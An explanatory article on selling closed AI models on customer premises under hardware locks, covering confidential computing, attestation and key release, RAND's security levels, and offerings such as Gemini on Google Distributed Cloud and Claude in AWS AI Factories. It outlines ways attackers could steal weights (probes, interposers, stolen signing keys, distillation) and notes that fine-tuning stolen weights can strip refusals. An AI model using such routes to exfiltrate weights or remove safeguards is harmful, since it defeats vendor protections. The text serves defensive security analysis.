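# Sealed appliances and hardware-locked delivery of proprietary AI models

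## What locked delivery is and whom it has to resist

In locked delivery, the company that owns an AI model (the vendor) sells it on a machine in the customer's own building and relies on encryption, special hardware and remote administration to keep the customer from copying it. The customer here means the organisation that houses the machine, its staff and anyone it lets in. The machine is often an appliance, a server or rack sold as a fixed unit of hardware and software. Some customers run theirs air-gapped, with no outside network connection, even to the vendor.

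The vendor wants to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the vendor. Locked delivery is for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and the many developers who publish their weights don't need it.

### Why the weights stay secret and the data stay home

Nearly all the expense of a model is in producing its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, which are fragments of words. Someone who steals the weights therefore avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the arrangement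 of its calculations, but RAND thought an attacker might infer that from the structure of the weights.

Besides money, the vendor has a safety reason to protect the weights. Much of what makes a model refuse dangerous requests is in them, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a modest amount of further training can remove those refusals while leaving the model's abilities intact. Someone who tricks a hosted model with a clever prompt gets a bad answer, but someone who holds the weights can make a permanently unrestricted copy and pass it on, and the vendor cannot recall it.

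Customers have their own reasons for wanting to run a model on their premises. Organisations in regulated industries often need assurance that the AI company's staff cannot see their data, and some must keep data in a particular place. NVIDIA, the chip maker, adds that firms that use a model heavily may prefer a predictable bill to a metered one.

For a long time, customers had to send their data off site to use a closed model, because the vendor would not release the weights. They could keep their data on site only by running a model with published weights. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture, a design for others to build from, that is meant to protect both the weights and the data. The vendor ships the model encrypted. The customer's machine produces evidence of its hardware and software, and a key server checks this evidence before releasing the key that decrypts the weights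 inside protected memory. The model runs on the customer's machine, and the vendor sees neither the questions nor the answers. NVIDIA, which sells the chips this design needs, promises that the vendor "retains exclusive control" of the weights on customer premises, but how far that holds depends heavily on which attackers one considers.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption at rest protects data on a disk, and encryption in transit protects data moving between machines. Both are routine, and they stop someone who only steals a drive or taps a cable, as long as the key is kept elsewhere. Encryption in use protects data while a processor computes with it, and this is the difficult part of locked delivery.

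While a model runs, its weights must exist in readable form somewhere inside the customer's machine, because the circuits that do the arithmetic need their true values. A typical step in a language model multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of weights W, so that each output is a sum of the form y₁ = W₁₁x₁ + W₁₂x₂ + … . The largest models repeat such steps over hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. Homomorphic encryption allows computing on numbers without decrypting them, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, dismisses it as too immature for the scale and speed that AI needs.

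Engineers can shrink that "somewhere" with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's own operating system cannot read. The hardware isolates the memory that the protected program uses and switches off the debugging features that would let an outsider pause the program and look inside. The protection has to be in hardware because anyone with enough privileges on the machine can disable a software guard. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual computer that runs inside a TEE. AI models run mostly on GPUs, which are separate chips from the main processor, so the protection also has to cover the GPU and the data passing between the two.

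The vendor also uses attestation to check that a distant machine has such a protected area and has loaded the right program into it. As the machine starts, it computes a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. The hardware signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key. The vendor's key server checks the signature, compares the list with the one it expects, and releases the decryption key if they match. Anyone who steals the signing key can forge the signed list. Attestation covers the chip and its software, but not the room or a probe clipped to the circuit board.

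Engineers call the whole approach confidential computing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, whose stated goal is only to make reading the protected data "not an economically or logically viable attack". Whether an attack is economically viable depends on what the data is worth, and weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce justify a far more expensive attack than most of the data that companies put in TEEs.

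### When the building belongs to the customer

Most writing on confidential computing assumes a cloud. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties: the model's owner, the data's owner, and the service provider that runs the machines. Their design relies on the service provider to guarantee, among other things, that the hardware's signing key has not leaked and that the provider's own operators have restricted access. This reliance is reasonable in a cloud. A provider such as Amazon or Google controls physical access to its data centres, can dismiss a dishonest technician, and would lose a great deal of business if customers' secrets leaked. The model's owner may not trust the provider completely, but both want to prevent theft.

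When the machine is in the customer's server room, the customer both owns the data and runs the machine. The customer is also the party from whom the vendor wants to hide the weights. The hardware or a contract must now provide the guarantees that the cloud company used to give.

Moving the hardware to the customer's premises takes away the vendor's control over the physical security that RAND recommends. Storing the weights with any standard cloud provider meets RAND's basic requirement for a guarded data centre. For stronger protection, RAND asks for at least two locked or staffed checkpoints between the street and the machines, hourly sweeps for intruders and monthly sweeps for planted devices. Above that level, it bans phones near the machines and requires further approval before any one or two people can reach them. On customer premises, the customer holds the keys to those checkpoints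 and writes the visitor log. The customer also has the appliance for years, while an intruder in a cloud data centre may get an hour with a server.

Besides giving up control, the vendor can't see how customers use the model. RAND recommends monitoring for suspicious query patterns and blocking them to catch distillation, which means training a rival model on a model's answers. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model's provider has no access to the customer's operational logs, so any such monitoring has to happen inside the machine.

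Most customers have reason not to steal a model, because they have signed contracts and have reputations to lose. But a customer organisation includes many people, and outsiders can recruit some of them. Experts consulted by RAND estimated that a capable criminal group using bribery or willing insiders would have a 60 to 80 per cent chance of succeeding against an average technology company.

### RAND's security levels and a ladder of adversaries

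The vocabulary that AI companies and researchers now use for this problem comes largely from the same 2024 report. RAND interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, defined as the protection that would probably stop it.

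| Attacker class | Who RAND has in mind | Rough scale of one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and more access | SL3 |
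| OC4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND first includes confidential computing at SL4. It wants the key that encrypts the weights to be created in the TEE and never to leave it. The TEE should run only audited and signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. It should also withstand physical attack, which RAND noted the GPU versions of 2024 did not. RAND thought nobody could yet reach SL5. At that level it expected every production copy of a model, including on-premises copies, to run in purpose-built sealed modules, but it knew of no such module.

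Locked delivery fits this scale poorly. RAND listed on-premises deployment among the five settings it considered, but its SL4 forbids third parties any access to the weights or the protected machines, and a customer is a third party that holds the machine. The experts also agreed much less about physical attacks than about ordinary hacking, so the scale is least certain where it matters most for an appliance. The attacker classes also combine money, skill and access into one number. Outsiders in the first three classes by definition start with no access to the organisation they attack, whereas a customer's most junior technician starts with plenty of access and perhaps no budget.

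For a machine on someone else's premises it is more useful to rank adversaries first by what they can touch:

- The user has a prompt box and nothing else. A user can question the model many thousands of times and attempt distillation, or look for an input that makes the surrounding software misbehave.
- The site administrator controls the software around the model, the storage, the network and the power switch. An administrator can copy the disks, inspect memory with ordinary tools, try to load altered software, or cut the machine off from the vendor, all without opening the case.
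- The technician can open the case. With purchasable tools and a few weeks, a technician can pull out drives and memory, plug in extra devices and attach probes to exposed wiring.
- The laboratory has specialists, months and custom equipment. It can build an interposer, a device placed between two components such as processor and memory to observe or alter the signals between them. It can also cut into chips, and ruin several machines while learning how.
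- The state can do all of this and can act far from the building. It may tamper with hardware before delivery, recruit staff at the vendor or the chip maker, use software flaws that nobody else has found, or simply seize the site. RAND's list of attacks runs as far as "military takeover".

The ladder matches RAND's classes only loosely. A laboratory's resources would fall around OC3 or OC4, and the state covers OC4 and OC5. The administrator and the technician are insiders, so RAND would put them in OC3 however little they spend. In a small organisation they may be the same person, since whoever runs the server usually has the key to its room.

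NVIDIA says its protection covers an administrator with full control of the host who tries to read the protected memory, take unencrypted weights off the disk or attach standard debugging tools. The protection does not cover physical attacks, side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use) or flaws in the vendor's own software inside the protected area. Physical attacks by the technician are therefore outside its stated scope. It also can't stop the user from distilling the model, because distillation needs only the model's answers, which have to leave the machine in readable form.

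### Confidential computing as a research priority since 2024

RAND's experts disagreed about much, but they agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next strategic step for protecting weights. In mid-2024, they did not consider it ready for production. Since then, OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI chips, and Google DeepMind has specified confidential computing for its highest-risk models in its Frontier Safety Framework. In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic named deployment to customers "without sharing the model with the customer" as one use of confidential computing.

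The fullest statement is the agenda Gekker and colleagues published in July 2026. They interviewed senior figures in AI and security, then asked 14 workshop participants from industry, government and civil society to score possible priorities. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance and a tamper-proof "secure weight module" eighth. Neither made the separate top ten for cost-effectiveness, a measure that gives lower scores to work that is hard to do or already under way.

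These documents are less independent of one another than they look. Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs co-wrote the RAND report, and Pattern Labs co-wrote the 2025 paper. Several people from the same company, now called Irregular, co-wrote the 2026 agenda, and the company helped design the agenda's workshop. The agenda discloses that Irregular sells security testing to AI companies. Still, there is no evident reason for the agenda to understate what TEEs can do, and its assessment is mixed. It says that confidential computing lets vendors run closed models on hardware they do not own, including on-premises servers, while keeping control of the weights. It also says that TEEs "were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries". Both statements can be true if the first is about resisting an administrator and the second is about resisting a laboratory or a state.

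For the hardest cases, they propose a secure weight module, a sealed device that would hold the weights, do all the computing itself and accept queries only through a narrow interface. It would have no operating system to attack. The tamper resistance alone could take 18 months to four years to develop, by estimates they collected from leading firms, and the complete module is probably several years from production. A user could still try to copy the model's abilities through distillation.

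Other recent work on the upper levels focuses on securing the site. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns RAND's top level into requirements for AI data centres. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility with one-way data links, fixed software and restricted physical access, which its designers say could be built today with proven technology. An appliance vendor can use the first two of these measures.

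## How vendors put closed models on customer premises

Vendors already sell closed models that run on customer premises without a secure weight module. They use servers built from commercial AI chips and protect the models with those chips' confidential computing features or, in Amazon's case, with security hardware of its own design. The strength of the protection depends a good deal on who supplies the server and whether it stays in contact with the vendor, and the products differ on both.

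### Gemini on machines that Google supplies

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud software that runs in a customer's building. Google sells it in air-gapped and connected forms. According to *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026), Google supplies purpose-built hardware to air-gapped customers, while connected customers run Google-managed software on their own hardware.

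On 27 August 2025 Google put Gemini, its main family of closed models, on general sale for the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud and opened a preview for the connected version. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) lists five early adopters. Three are public bodies in Singapore (the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, GovTech Singapore and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency), and two are companies (the Japanese telecom operator KDDI and Liquid C2). They mostly wanted to keep their data local. The Home Team agency's chief AI officer, for example, praised a managed platform that did not compromise its data residency rules.

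The launch models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, running on NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. The platform supports confidential computing on both CPUs and GPUs. Google presents this as protection for the customer's data, but it can also hide the model weights from the customer.

Google extended the air-gapped product in October 2026. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash and NVIDIA's HGX B300 systems, which use the newer Blackwell Ultra chips, are now generally available there. Google also opened a preview of a search tool that lets staff ask Gemini about their own documents, audio and video, and keeps the index and conversations inside the customer's perimeter. Google aims these additions at defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure.

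The air-gapped product is a small private cloud, and Gemini is one of many programs on it. Customers can run their own virtual machines and models alongside it, including open models such as Google's Gemma and those of the French company Mistral. The October update added data-analysis software from Teradata, a chat system from Mattermost, and tools from Solo.io for connecting AI agents to other programs. RAND's SL4 allows only audited and signed code inside the protected area that holds the weights. Google can meet that condition only if Gemini runs alone in its own protected area, and the boundary of that area must then keep out software that the customer chose, installed and controls.

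An air gap also prevents the vendor from using its simplest safeguard, which is to cut off a machine that stops reporting. Google has no live link to an air-gapped site, so it cannot detect over a network that someone has opened a cabinet or revoke a key remotely. Gemini's protections there have to work without Google's help.

Google sells another product with nearly the same name, the "Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped appliance", which is easy to mistake for a sealed Gemini box. Google Cloud lists text recognition, speech-to-text and translation among the appliance's AI services, but not Gemini. The appliance is a rugged case that weighs about 45 kilograms and holds three server blades and a network switch. It has wheels and carry handles, and two people can move it between vehicles, tents and makeshift buildings.

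The encryption on this case protects the customer's data from anyone who steals or captures the case. Google ships YubiKeys, small hardware security keys, separately from the case to unlock its disks. A customer with its own hardware security module, a device built to guard keys, can store the keys there instead. Either way, the customer controls the keys, whereas a vendor that wants to hide a model from the customer needs to control them itself.

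### Gemini on a Dell server that the customer buys

For connected customers, Google supplies and manages the software, and the customer buys, installs and maintains the hardware, as Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* sets out. The software runs only on a configuration that Google has certified. In mid-2026 that configuration was a single Dell server, and Google Cloud published its parts list:

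| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Chassis | Dell XE9680 |
| Main processors | Two Intel Xeon Platinum 8592+, 64 cores each |
| Main memory | 2 TB of DDR5 at 5600 MT/s, on plug-in modules |
| GPUs | Eight NVIDIA H200, on one HGX assembly |
| Drives for the operating system | Two of 960 GB, the second a mirror of the first |
| Drives for system functions | Two of 15.36 TB, also mirrored |
| Drives for the confidential virtual machines | Six of 15.36 TB |
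| Network | Two Mellanox ConnectX-6 adapters with two 100-gigabit ports each, and one 1-gigabit Broadcom adapter |
| Management controller | Dell iDRAC9 Datacenter |
| Power | Six supplies of 2,800 watts |

All the drives are certified to FIPS, a US government standard for encryption equipment. The management controller is a small separate computer that lets someone administer the server even when it is switched off.

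Apart from Google's software, this is a standard machine. Anyone with the money can buy the same chassis, processors and GPUs, and practise opening, probing and damaging a spare before touching the one that holds Gemini. A spare of Google's purpose-built air-gapped hardware would be harder to buy.

The list also shows roughly how much data a thief would have to carry away. Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the eight hold about 1.1 TB. A model that runs from that memory cannot have weights much larger than that, so the full weights would fit many times over on one of the server's larger drives. Moving a copy would therefore be easy, and the thief's difficulty would be getting a readable one.

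Google's ordering process gives the customer time alone with the hardware. The customer must buy the server and install it on its premises before ordering Gemini. Next, it sends Google the machine's service tags, along with access keys for an Intel service that Google uses when checking the machine. A Google technician then visits to install and configure the software. A customer who meant to steal the model could therefore fit a probe before any weights arrive. Attestation would not reveal the probe, so Google would rely on its technician to notice it.

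The model runs in confidential virtual machines, and the customer's questions and the model's answers stay on the local network. The virtual machines shut down if the connection to Google fails for more than 30 minutes, so an organisation that must keep working through longer network failures would need the air-gapped version.

In mid-2026, the only model Google listed for this server was Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a version that accepts up to 128,000 tokens at a time. In April 2026, Google had opened a preview of its latest Flash models for connected customers on Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Techedt's *Dell and NVIDIA build out on-premises stack for enterprise AI agents* reports a preview of Gemini 3.0 on a newer Dell server, the XE9780, with NVIDIA's confidential computing. The customer Google quoted in April was Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services arm. Its chief executive said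 the company uses Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud to analyse factory sensor data for maintenance and quality control, but did not mention which form it runs.

### Gemini at Cirrascale

Cirrascale, a San Diego company that rents out AI computing, announced its own version of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud on 22 April 2026. The company adds software for serving the model, hardware configurations tuned for Gemini, and support staff. It offers connected and fully air-gapped deployments. Cirrascale did not name a customer or a particular Gemini model in the announcement.

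Accounts differ on where the servers are located. Some press reports describe a Gemini server at the customer's own site. In its press release, Cirrascale (2026) instead offers customers Gemini within their own infrastructure "in Cirrascale data centers", and its chief executive uses the phrase "on-premises with Cirrascale". Both descriptions may be accurate, since the company also writes that customers can run Gemini wherever their data is. But the only location named in the release is Cirrascale's data centres, and "on-premises" there means hardware reserved for one customer in a data centre the customer doesn't own.

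The security of the weights depends more on where the server is than on what the deployment is called. If the server is in a Cirrascale building, the customer using Gemini cannot open the case, and most of its staff can only send prompts. Cirrascale's technicians have physical access, much as a cloud provider's do. If the server is at the customer's site, the security of the weights depends much more on the hardware, including the tamper protection that Cirrascale claims for it.

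### Claude in AWS AI Factories

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, launched AI Factories on 2 December 2025, describing them as its own AI infrastructure placed in the customer's data centre (AWS, 2025). A year later, at its re:Invent conference, AWS added Anthropic's Claude to AI Factories. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) calls this the first time Claude models have been available on customer premises.

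The customer provides space and power, and AWS installs and runs everything else. Wheatley (2026) writes in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that companies have to provide the physical data centre hardware, but Amazon's account of its own product is more reliable.

An AI Factory can be far larger than Google's single Dell server. AWS offers its own Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips as well as NVIDIA's B200 and GB200, and says customers can scale up to thousands of GPUs. AWS estimates that installation normally takes three to six months after the customer hands over a prepared data centre, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). A factory may serve one organisation or a group the customer picks, such as the agencies of one government.

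Programs reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models, with the same commands as in the public cloud. The models include Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that access to Claude Fable depends on the country. Whatever the reason for the restriction, choosing which models go to which countries limits what a thief can take, because nobody can steal the strongest model from an appliance that never receives it.

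Amazon names three organisations that are "looking to" bring Claude on-premises: the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian legal software company Forlex, and Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled energy company. Wheatley reports that Akbank already uses it for customer support and risk management. Amazon's more cautious wording is probably right, because it would have every reason to advertise a live customer. Forlex's co-chief executive calls the factory a "natural next step", which also suggests that the deployment is still planned. On AWS's product page, the statements from Petrobras and from Humain, a company for which AWS is building a very large site, praise AI Factories without mentioning Claude.

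AWS's product page lists OpenAI models alongside Claude, with all computing done in the customer's data centre, but does not name the OpenAI models. Business Quarter describes them as proprietary and says that availability will vary by location.

Unlike Google's air-gapped form, an AWS AI Factory stays connected over AWS's own network to a cloud region that the customer selects. Administration goes through that region, but questions, answers and files stay in the building unless the customer chooses to send them out. Cornelißen found no description of fully offline operation from either AWS or Anthropic. The customer's data stays private, but the customer still depends on its suppliers, who decide which models it may run and when new ones arrive.

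Like the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, this arrangement again puts a cloud provider between the model's owner and the customer, though here the provider works in the customer's building. AWS's staff install and maintain the machines, and Anthropic can reasonably accept assurances from AWS that it could not accept from a bank or an oil company. But the customer still controls physical access, and it can agree with AWS on the nationality and security clearance of the operating staff. A government that wanted the weights could use such an agreement to have its own citizens operate the machines.

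Amazon says only that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements for protecting the weights. It makes more specific claims about Nitro, the hardware and firmware that AWS uses to restrict access to its servers. The newest version, Nitro v7, provides what Amazon calls Zero Operator Access for both Trainium chips and NVIDIA GPUs, meaning that AWS's own operators cannot reach what is running there. According to Сизов (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, Amazon gave Nitro v7 as one reason why Anthropic allowed Claude onto customer premises.

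If AWS's own engineers cannot log in and read a chip's memory, a customer's administrator, who has fewer privileges on the machine, should not be able to either. But the promise covers operators' access to customer data, not whether the weights would stay secret if a customer opened the cabinet and attached equipment to the circuit board. Cornelißen also looked for an independent test of Zero Operator Access and found none, so for now the claim rests on AWS's word.

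Сизов suggests a commercial reason for Anthropic to accept the remaining risk. Companies increasingly run open models on their own hardware because they then don't have to trust an AI company with their data. Without AI Factories, a closed model could not run in the data centres of some of the largest and most heavily regulated organisations.

### SpaceXAI's models on Dell servers

Dell sells a range of servers, storage and software called the Dell AI Factory with NVIDIA, which is unrelated to AWS AI Factories. The customer buys Dell's machines and chooses the models.

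SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, plans to bring its latest models to this platform, according to Techedt, with NVIDIA's confidential computing protecting both the weights and the customer's data. NVIDIA describes this in the present tense, as a use of confidential computing on its Blackwell GPUs. Neither source names a customer, a particular model or a server, so it is hard to tell how far along the product is. NVIDIA lists "proprietary model weights" among the things it protects, which is more direct than Amazon's account of Claude.

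NVIDIA offers several ways to set up confidential computing, which differ in who runs the machine. A model can run in a confidential virtual machine or in confidential containers, which are smaller protected packages of software, on a host computer that someone else administers. In NVIDIA's newer Confidential Bare-Metal arrangement, the AI company runs and checks a dedicated machine itself and does not have to trust the owner of the building. That would suit a vendor placing a valuable model with a customer it does not know, but NVIDIA has not linked SpaceXAI's models to any one of these options.

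Dell's new hardware could also let vendors lock larger models. Its XE9812 uses NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 design, which joins 72 GPUs in a rack, and NVIDIA says its protection now covers all 72 and the links between them as a single area. The Dell server that Google certified for connected customers has eight GPUs, so a model too big for it would have to run across several machines.

Smaller vendors use the same technology. Deepgram, which makes speech software, works with the security company Fortanix to keep the weights of its voice models encrypted while they run on regulated customers' premises.

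Some of the products Dell advertises under this heading are not locked models. OpenAI's coding tool Codex is to connect to Dell's data platform so that it can work with a company's code and documents, but this doesn't put OpenAI's weights on the company's premises. Dell also offers many open models for download, including versions of DeepSeek, Kimi, Gemma and NVIDIA's Nemotron, and customers can copy those freely.

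### Cohere and Mistral

The Canadian company Cohere sells private deployments of its language models, and Mistral sells self-hosted ones. It is not established whether either company uses hardware to lock its closed weights. A vendor can also deliver a model as ordinary software and rely on a licence and a contract to stop the customer from copying it.

Mistral's appearance on Google's and Dell's platforms does not settle the matter, because neither case involves closed weights. Google counts Mistral among the open models that its air-gapped product supports, and Dell lists Mistral Small 4 for download. Techedt names Mistral as a Dell partner but mentions confidential computing only for the Google and SpaceXAI models.

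If only a contract protects the weights, an administrator can copy them with an ordinary file command. The vendor may never find out, and if it does, it can only sue. A lawsuit does little against a single employee who takes a copy home, because the contract binds the employer and the employee may be hard to trace.

### The offerings side by side

| Offering | Who supplies the hardware | Connected to the vendor? | Models | What the vendor claims protects the weights |
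|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, air-gapped | Google | No | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at launch; 3.5 Flash since October 2026 | Confidential computing on processors and GPUs |
| Gemini, connected | The customer buys a certified Dell server | Yes, constantly | Gemini 2.5 Flash; newer Flash models in preview | Confidential virtual machines with remote attestation |
| Gemini at Cirrascale | Cirrascale, in its own data centres; press reports also describe customer sites | Either | Gemini, version not named | Google's protections, plus tamper protection |
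| Claude in AWS AI Factories | AWS; the customer gives space and power | Yes, through an AWS region | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku; Fable in some countries | Unspecified measures that meet Anthropic's requirements; Nitro v7 |
| SpaceXAI on Dell | The customer buys Dell servers | Not stated | SpaceXAI's "latest models" | NVIDIA confidential computing |
| Cohere private deployment | Not established | Not established | Cohere's models | Hardware lock not established |
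| Mistral self-hosted | Not established | Not established | Mistral's models | None needed for open models; hardware lock on closed ones not established |

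## Encrypted storage and the release of the decryption key

A locked model is stored on the customer's drives as an encrypted file. Anyone with access to those drives can copy the file, but the copy is useless without the decryption key. The protection therefore depends on releasing the key only to approved machines running approved software.

NVIDIA has published the fullest account of how to store encrypted models and release their decryption keys on customer premises. In 2026 it issued two reference architectures, one for confidential virtual machines and one for confidential containers. The decryption key takes nearly the same route in both.

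### Delivering the encrypted model

The vendor encrypts the weights before they leave its own systems. A common method, envelope encryption, uses two keys. If W stands for the weights, K for a data key and M for a master key, the vendor ships

Enc(K, W) together with Enc(M, K)

and guards M. The key service then handles only a short key and never the terabyte-sized file, and the vendor can withdraw one customer's key without disturbing the others.

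In the virtual machine architecture, the vendor also builds the software image that runs the model. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, this image holds the program that answers requests, the software that gathers attestation evidence, the GPU libraries and very little else, and it has no remote login. The encrypted weights can be stored inside the image or on separate storage, or the machine can download them after it starts. The choice makes little difference to security, since the host computer has access only to encrypted data in each case.

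The customer's staff or contractors then set up the server and launch an image whose contents they cannot read. The security company Fortanix sells software for this arrangement. Its guide, *Create and Run AMD SEV-SNP Application*, calls the model owner the "publisher" and the enterprise the "consumer".

In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the vendor loads its keys, along with its rules for releasing them, into a key management service on the customer's premises. The encrypted weights and the key may therefore be in the same building, separated only by the key service. RAND's stricter SL4 standard requires the key to be created inside the TEE and never leave it. In NVIDIA's design, the key first exists outside the TEE, where an attacker can try to steal it.

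### Measuring the software as it starts

Before the service releases a key, it needs a reliable record of what the machine has loaded. Measured boot provides one. As the virtual machine starts, each stage takes the fingerprint of the next piece of software before running it, and the hardware folds that fingerprint into a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite. If R is the register's value and c is the next component, then

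R(new) = H( R(old) ‖ H(c) )

where H is the fingerprint function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. Someone who alters a driver cannot repair the record later, because that would mean finding an input that makes H produce a chosen output, and nobody knows a practical way to do so.

Intel processors record a measurement of the virtual machine's firmware in one register and measurements of the rest of the start-up sequence in others, as Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* explains. NVIDIA's design measures everything from the bootloader to the program that runs the model, including any settings that matter to the vendor's policy. If an administrator adds a tool that writes the decrypted weights to disk, the measurements change and the key is not released.

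Legitimate updates also change the measurements, so the vendor has to record and approve the new values before the production key can be released again. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* applies the same rule in an emergency. The operator may relaunch or replace a failed virtual machine, but if the repair changes a measured part, the key service withholds the key until someone reviews and registers the new measurement.

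Measured boot records which software started, but it doesn't detect flaws in that software. An approved program with a serious bug still produces the measurements the vendor expects.

### How the key reaches the model

With the image, the policy and the key in place, NVIDIA describes this sequence:

1. The operator launches the confidential virtual machine on a server whose GPUs are in confidential computing mode. This setting admits only a verified confidential virtual machine and encrypts the GPU's traffic.
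2. The verifier, the program that checks attestation evidence, issues a nonce, a random number for one use only.
3. Software inside the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the GPU, along with the measurements of the virtual machine itself, and binds all of it to the nonce.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with the expected measurements, called reference values, and with the vendor's policy.
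5. The key broker, the part of the key service that hands out keys, confirms who is asking and what the verifier decided.
6. The broker sends the model key into the virtual machine over an encrypted channel.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and begins to accept requests.

The nonce stops a customer from recording the evidence when an unaltered machine starts and submitting it later from an altered one. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce together, so old evidence fails the check. The verifier also rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features, revoked certificates and a GPU in the wrong mode.

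The channel in step 6 needs its own protection because the messages cross a network that the customer runs. Typically the virtual machine creates a one-time pair of keys in protected memory and puts the public key into the signed evidence. The broker encrypts the model key with that public key, so only the virtual machine can decrypt it. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, lists attacks on the equivalent channel in Amazon's cloud, where an attacker may listen to the traffic or interfere with it, and covers operational risks that remain when the cryptography is correct. The firm warns that a key service brings new threats even when one company provides both the service and the protected area.

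The container architecture adds Kubernetes, a system for running many programs across a group of servers. Each group of containers starts inside its own small confidential virtual machine, and software inside that machine requests the key. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for containers, the evidence also includes the container's image and security policy. A Kubernetes administrator can ordinarily run commands inside any container, but NVIDIA says that a fixed policy inside the virtual machine blocks such commands from the host.

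The model should stay locked if any step fails. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* tells installers to try a changed disk image, a different number of virtual processors, a GPU in the wrong mode and expired reference data, and to check that the key stays locked each time. These are instructions, not published results. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes one validated installation that uses Fortanix's verifier and key manager on a Dell XE7745 server with two AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs.

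### Checking the processor and the GPU together

The weights pass through the processor's protected memory on their way to the GPU, so the vendor needs evidence about both chips. Checking both together is called composite attestation. Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, checks the processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. It then puts both results into one signed token, which can cover up to eight GPUs (Intel, 2026).

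Intel says a GPU on its own is not a complete TEE. The processor's protected area has to establish trust in the GPU and manage the data going in and out of it. According to Google Cloud, the GPU's driver runs inside the virtual machine and sets up the secure session with the GPU. Google therefore advises customers to turn on Secure Boot, which loads only signed drivers. If an attacker replaced the driver, the evidence about the GPU would pass through software the attacker chose.

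In Intel's sample token, each GPU has an entry recording that debugging is off, the signature is valid, and the driver and firmware match NVIDIA's reference values. Both entries carry the same nonce, which shows that the reports are equally fresh but not that the GPUs are in the same server. An attacker might therefore try to combine genuine reports from different machines. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal et al., 2026) proposes a token format for Intel virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The format lets a key service confirm that the virtual machine, processor and GPUs are "cryptographically bound and jointly trusted" before it releases a secret. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, not a standard, and does not cover machines in a customer's own building.

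### Signatures that lead back to the chip makers

A vendor that has never seen the customer's server has to rely on signatures. Each NVIDIA GPU has a key fused into the chip, and a small fixed part of the chip uses this key to establish the GPU's identity (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the hardware prevents changes to that firmware until the next reset. To check a report, the verifier follows a chain of certificates from that GPU up to its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate. Processors work similarly. On AMD chips a separate security processor signs the report, and on Intel chips a dedicated software module produces it. The certificates lead back to AMD or Intel.

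A valid signature is not enough, because an administrator could install a validly signed driver from two years ago that has a known security flaw. NVIDIA therefore runs three services for verifiers, together called the Attestation Suite. One evaluates the evidence, another supplies reference manifests (signed lists of the fingerprints that each driver and firmware version should have), and the third reports which certificates NVIDIA has revoked. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users whose driver or firmware has been revoked to switch to a version that hasn't.

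The vendor has to trust AMD or Intel, as well as NVIDIA, to keep their signing keys secret and publish correct reference values. It also has to trust that a customer attacking a chip in private can't extract the chip's own signing key, since a stolen key is enough to forge the attestation evidence.

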